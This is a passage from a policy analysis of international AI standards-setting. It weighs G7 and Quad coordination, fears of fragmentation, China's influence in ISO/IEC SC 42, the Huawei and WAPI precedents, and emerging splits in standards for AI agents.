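The G7 broke more sharply with its earlier position at Montréal, where it dropped both its support for private sector-led standards and its aim of interoperability between AI governance frameworks (G7, 2025). It mentioned standards only once, alongside investment and supply chain transparency, as a way to counter "non-market practices", a phrase that Western governments mostly use about China. This suggests that standards have become part of the effort to secure supplies, much as they did in the Quad, although a single phrase is weak evidence.

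The ministers also changed their wording from "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in 2024 to "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI in Montréal and Paris. The change followed the return of the Trump administration, which had already removed "safety" from the name of the US government's AI institute.

In Paris, the G7 (2026) brought back the contact group but not the earlier language on AI standards. Two other items resemble standards work, though they aren't labeled that way. The ministers planned talks with members of an international network of government testing bodies on making AI risk assessments comparable, which is hardly possible without some agreement on methods. They also endorsed a shared vocabulary for describing how open an AI model is, and standards committees often do this kind of work.

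The leaders did not fill the gap when they met in Evian from 15 to 17 June. In their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and cybersecurity experts to study the most advanced models but did not mention technical standards for them. They did call for "common standards" in assessing AI models in a G7 text on children's safety online, but only to measure the models' effect on minors. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes the phrase without that limit, which makes it look like a general agreement on testing AI.

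The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, as techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported. Like the Quad's accelerator, the scheme concerns who may obtain AI from whom. Days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and the company shut them down worldwide. The other members therefore had good reason to care more about access than about standards.

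### Are the texts too general to matter?

CAIDP welcomed the Hiroshima process but told the G7 in 2025 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". A critic could also make the narrower complaint that the Hiroshima texts are too general to change what any standards committee writes.

The Hiroshima code of conduct and the ministers' declarations from 2023 to 2026 name no AI standard that the G7 wants written or changed. SC 42 had been working on ISO/IEC 42001 for three years before the code appeared. Hersey noted that even companies that report under the code often point to EU legislation as the source of their practices. A law with penalties is likely to influence them more than Action 10.

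The G7's defenders can fairly argue that the declaration is deliberately general, because telling SC 42 what to put in a standard would be the kind of government-imposed approach the ministers oppose. But that does not explain why the ministers could not say which subjects most need a standard, as they came close to doing for quantum technology. The contact group has lasted five years, which is slightly better evidence in the G7's favor because officials do not usually keep attending meetings they find useless, but this evidence remains weak as long as the group publishes no results.

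Support for the code outside the G7 may matter more. By March 2026, 66 countries and regions had joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan set up in 2024 for governments that support the process. If a G7 country proposed a standard in SC 42 based on the code, many of the governments concerned might already have endorsed its ideas, although their national bodies would still have to judge the draft. The ministers' declarations from 2024 to 2026 do not propose such a standard.

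## Would allied coordination split AI standards?

The Quad and the G7 both support international standards, but critics of technology alliances argue that a bloc defined against China gives China a reason to write its own standards and set up its own forums. Other countries would then have to choose between the two. This fragmentation, the growth of incompatible standards for the same thing, would make companies that sell in both markets pay to comply twice and make it harder for governments to agree on shared safety standards.

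At Common Code's launch in October 2020, CNAS chief executive Richard Fontaine listed several likely complaints, including that a group of democracies would provoke autocracies by excluding them. He replied that the stakes were too high to wait, according to the transcript from CNAS (2020). His reply gives a reason to accept the risk but doesn't show that the risk is small.

China's government has made a similar complaint. Its Global AI Governance Initiative opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reads this passage as a criticism of the United States. The passage also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain, so its main target may well be export controls on chips.

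More than two dozen American standards organisations wrote to the US Commerce Department in 2019, after it restricted dealings with Huawei. They warned that shutting out companies with a large market presence could lead to competing standards and "lengthy and destructive 'standards wars'" (Hill, 2019, *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions*). Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) reported in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* that American and European standards experts thought barring China would probably destroy the international standards system.

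These warnings are about excluding China, which the Quad and G7 texts do not propose. Sheehan and Feldgoise even recommend that the United States and its allies build on the Quad's work by sharing information on attempts to manipulate standards bodies.

The worry about safety is more speculative. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the most advanced AI systems will work together across borders only if many countries help write the interface standards and then adopt them. It adds that SC 42's members mostly lack deep technical expertise in AI. So wide membership does not guarantee good safety standards.

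Defenders reply that coordination inside shared bodies does not create a second set of standards. If the Quad's experts confer before an SC 42 meeting, the committee still votes on one draft. This is a good answer, but a shared body can also produce a split. Sheehan and Feldgoise point out that when factions cannot agree, an organisation may publish several options and let the market choose, as ISO's committee on shipping containers did.

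Defenders also say that countries that stay out of standards bodies let others lead them. Joe Bhatia, then head of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), warned in 2019 that rivals were "clamoring for leadership roles" that Americans held. His point supports sending experts, which a country can do without an alliance. Allies help most when a small firm or civil society group could not afford to take part alone. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite an estimate that keeping one engineer on standards committees may cost a company more than $300,000 a year.

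### What a bloc could do in a vote

Under the ISO/IEC rules, a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are against it. If 36 participating members of SC 42 voted, including every country in the groups below, it would take ten votes against to defeat the draft and 27 in favour to pass it.

| Group | Votes | Share of 36 | Can block alone if no more than this many vote | Further votes needed to pass a draft |
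|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Common Code*'s ten | 10 | 28% | 39 | 17 |
| G7 | 7 | 19% | 27 | 20 |
| Quad | 4 | 11% | 15 | 23 |
| China | 1 | 3% | 3 | 26 |

Only *Common Code*'s ten could block the draft, and no group could pass one of its own without many outside votes.

In practice, delegations seldom vote as blocs. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe reports of Chinese bloc voting as exceptions that tend to come from organisations whose members are governments, such as the ITU.

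The committee can also revise a blocked draft and hold another vote, or publish it as a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. But since October 2026, a project is cancelled automatically if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. A bloc might therefore kill a project by voting down successive drafts until its time runs out.

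### How much influence China has gained

China has a substantial but limited role in SC 42. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), from a European project that follows Chinese standards work, says more than 100 Chinese experts have registered with the committee. Chinese experts lead two of its working groups, on data and on computational approaches to AI. They have also led six published documents and were leading five more in December 2025.

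In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* counted 31 published SC 42 standards. China's six all date from 2024 or earlier, so they make up at most about a fifth of them. Two of the six are technical reports, which give information but set no requirements, and two are technical specifications. Most cover fairly dry subjects, such as data quality and measuring how well a model classifies, but one covers keeping automated AI systems under control.

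Guidance on the risks of generative AI is the most important of the five projects under way. People who write an early draft often have an outsized effect on the final text, according to Sheehan and Feldgoise, so a count of documents understates the importance of leading this project. Other countries' experts can still change the draft, and the United States keeps the chair until the end of 2027, according to ISO.

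Across ISO, China took part in 668 committees in 2021, up from 465 in 2005. Only the United Kingdom and Germany took part in more. But China ran only the sixth-highest number of committee secretariats, which are leadership roles. It had 69 in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016.

Sheehan and Feldgoise also looked for evidence of manipulation. They reviewed 15 submissions to a US government inquiry from American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations. One described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the problem existed. The sample is small, and companies may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China. Still, the submissions are better evidence than the opinion article that *Common Code* relied on. They don't rule out manipulation, though. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Chinese participants at two telecommunications meetings had received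 orders to vote for Huawei's proposal.

The ITU is easier to influence. China pays companies for each proposal they submit to international bodies, and participants complain that dozens of poor ones reach ITU committees. Some American companies have left as a result, and much of the industry ignores the standards those committees produce, so counting Chinese proposals there would overstate China's influence on the technology people use.

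But an ITU standard can be useful to China even if few foreigners follow it, because China can get a domestic standard through the ITU and then require it at home as an international one, which is easier to defend under WTO rules. Clingendael's *China’s rise as a standards power* gives a more worried account, in which the Chinese state keeps control over standards for technologies like AI so that they serve its geopolitical aims. This is a plausible description of what China wants, but weaker evidence that China gets its way in SC 42, where it has one vote.

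### When American companies stayed away from Huawei

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to export to it. Sharing technical information can count as exporting, so engineers no longer knew whether they could discuss a draft standard with Huawei staff in the room. Six days later the department issued a temporary licence that allowed several kinds of dealings with Huawei, but the only standards work it covered was on 5G.

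In response, some standards organisations suspended Huawei's membership, and others kept it out of technical work. ANSI maintained that open standards meetings were unaffected. According to the law firm Gesmer Updegrove's *Department of Commerce Announces Safe Harbor for Huawei Participation* (2020), some organisations decided they were complying with the rules, but cautious American companies concluded otherwise. Those companies "self-isolated", and Huawei went on influencing 5G standards without them.

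The department took five years to fix this. In June 2020 it let companies release some low-level technology and software to Huawei in standards bodies, but industry said the definitions still discouraged participation. By then companies were also unsure about attending meetings with other firms on the list. A second rule, in September 2022, covered many of those firms but left out more than 400 that the department had listed under other provisions. The third rule, in July 2024, removed certain technology and software released for standards work from the export regulations entirely, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024).

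The department concluded in the Federal Register (2024) that losing American participation threatened national security far more than these limited releases did. It also said that standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. Much of its evidence came from companies that wanted looser rules, and the department did not count the standards that turned out worse for American firms. But its account is more credible because a government rarely admits that its own security measure has damaged security.

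The Huawei case is strong evidence against restrictions that make it risky to attend standards meetings with Chinese engineers, but much weaker evidence against allies preparing for those meetings together.

### What WAPI cost and achieved

China tried to require its own technical standard long before anyone proposed an alliance of technology democracies. In 2003 it announced that wireless network equipment sold in China would have to use WAPI, a Chinese alternative to the security built into Wi-Fi. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of the few Chinese companies that had access to the encryption method. The United States objected, and in April 2004 China suspended the requirement indefinitely.

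China then proposed WAPI as an international standard. In 2006 the national bodies in ISO and IEC rejected it and approved a rival standard from IEEE, an engineering association based in the United States. Chinese officials complained that the process was unfair.

WAPI had almost no success outside China, but it survived at home after the defeat. The first iPhone officially sold in China, in 2009, had no Wi-Fi. Chinese regulators came to accept phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and manufacturers included both. They paid for a second system that brought their customers little benefit, although no reliable figure exists for the total cost.

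WAPI weakens the critics' claim about what causes standards to split, since China built a separate standard without a hostile bloc to provoke it. It also limits the defenders' reply, because the shared process worked and one of the world's largest markets still ended up with two standards. China's government lost in that process but could still decide what companies sold in China.

### Splits that already exist

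Chinese AI standards already differ from SC 42's in places. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025) reports that China has adopted the committee's standards on terminology and AI management systems. But in October 2025 China published a national standard for assessing how well organisations manage AI risk. Its description of the process follows SC 42's guidance, but it adds a Chinese model for grading risks.

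China leads the drafting of the international guidance on generative AI, and experts from Alibaba Cloud contribute to it. They are also the main drafters of a proposed Chinese standard on the same subject. At a meeting in December 2025, one of them said they would borrow the international framework, but that its technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. SESEC expected the changes to be too large for the Chinese text to count as an adoption of the international one. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the Chinese standard first.

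Domestic law is a more likely cause of this split than exclusion, which cannot explain why the Chinese experts are departing from a text they lead. Three national standards on large language models, published the same month, support Chinese regulations on generative AI. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped write the first two.

Allied pressure may matter more to China's wider plans. Yang Lei, of the institute that runs China's AI standards committee, told the December meeting that the country was moving from reliance on foreign chips, models and testing methods to a "closed-loop" system in which it supplies all of them itself. Yang attributed the shift to the progress of Chinese models and hardware. American controls on chip exports also gave China a much stronger reason to want such a system than anything in the Quad's principles on standards.

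The allies also regulate AI differently from each other. The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for high-risk systems and leaves much of the technical detail to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the European Commission has accepted one of their standards and published a reference to it, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The United States has no comparable federal law.

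CEN and CENELEC have adopted SC 42's vocabulary, as China has, but they are writing a separate quality management standard for the EU AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act requires providers to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore have more to do before it can sell in Europe.

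At the *Common Code* launch, Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, warned that "peeling off individual EU member states" could weaken Europe's common position. The proposed alliance would give votes to four EU countries but not to the EU itself, although EU law decides which standards carry legal weight in all four.

Businesses complain about differences among allies as well as about China. In TECH7's *Enabling Trust, Innovation, and Prosperity in the Digital Age* (2025), technology associations from the G7 asked their governments to avoid policies that worsen regulatory fragmentation within the group. Faveri, Shank and colleagues found in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025) that companies were unsure which AI frameworks and standards to follow, and attributed this to how many there are. The Hiroshima code of conduct adds to that number.

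### Splits that remain forecasts

In July 2025 Chinese premier Li Qiang presented an action plan on global AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The plan's thirteen points cover data standards, safety, infrastructure and development. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expects China to use the new organisation to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the United Nations. But as of May 2026, it was unclear what the organisation would do, and developing countries had not backed it.

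China would mostly be moving decisions to bodies where governments have more control, rather than leaving the international system. Its plan calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI and development, and China and Zambia chair a group of about eighty supporters. If AI standards also went through the UN, companies and independent experts would probably lose influence, even if every country still used the same standards.

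There is little evidence so far for the prediction that other countries will have to choose. Basu notes that developing countries buy Chinese AI products and attend Chinese training without endorsing China's approach. Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases of Chinese companies using standards to lock countries into their technology, apart from some railway projects. China has signed many agreements with other governments to recognise each other's standards, but Chinese experts said these had "no substance".

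American policy makes the argument about absence more pressing. Basu reports that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan seeks to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies", but that the administration has also cut staff and funding for cyber diplomacy. Having fewer people to send to meetings makes it harder to counter that influence. The administration also withdrew from the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and from a forum that helps countries build cyber expertise.

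The formal standards bodies have stayed more united. SC 42's parent committee met in Chengdu in November 2025, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) lists 27 countries as participating members at the meeting. They include China, Russia, all four Quad countries and nine of the ten countries that *Common Code* proposed for its alliance. ISO, IEC and the ITU held a joint summit on AI standards in Seoul the following month. The ITU has no vote in SC 42, but it can comment on drafts and propose projects, which gives the organisations a way to avoid writing duplicate standards.

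A split may cause the most trouble in standards for AI agents. In December 2025 China was preparing nine national documents on agents, seven of which cover how they identify themselves, find each other, exchange information and use tools. SESEC reports that these could later become mandatory standards. American companies have their own protocols for some of these functions, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. With two different management standards, a company may have to undergo a second audit, but incompatible protocols could stop its agents from working with Chinese ones unless someone builds and maintains a translator between them.
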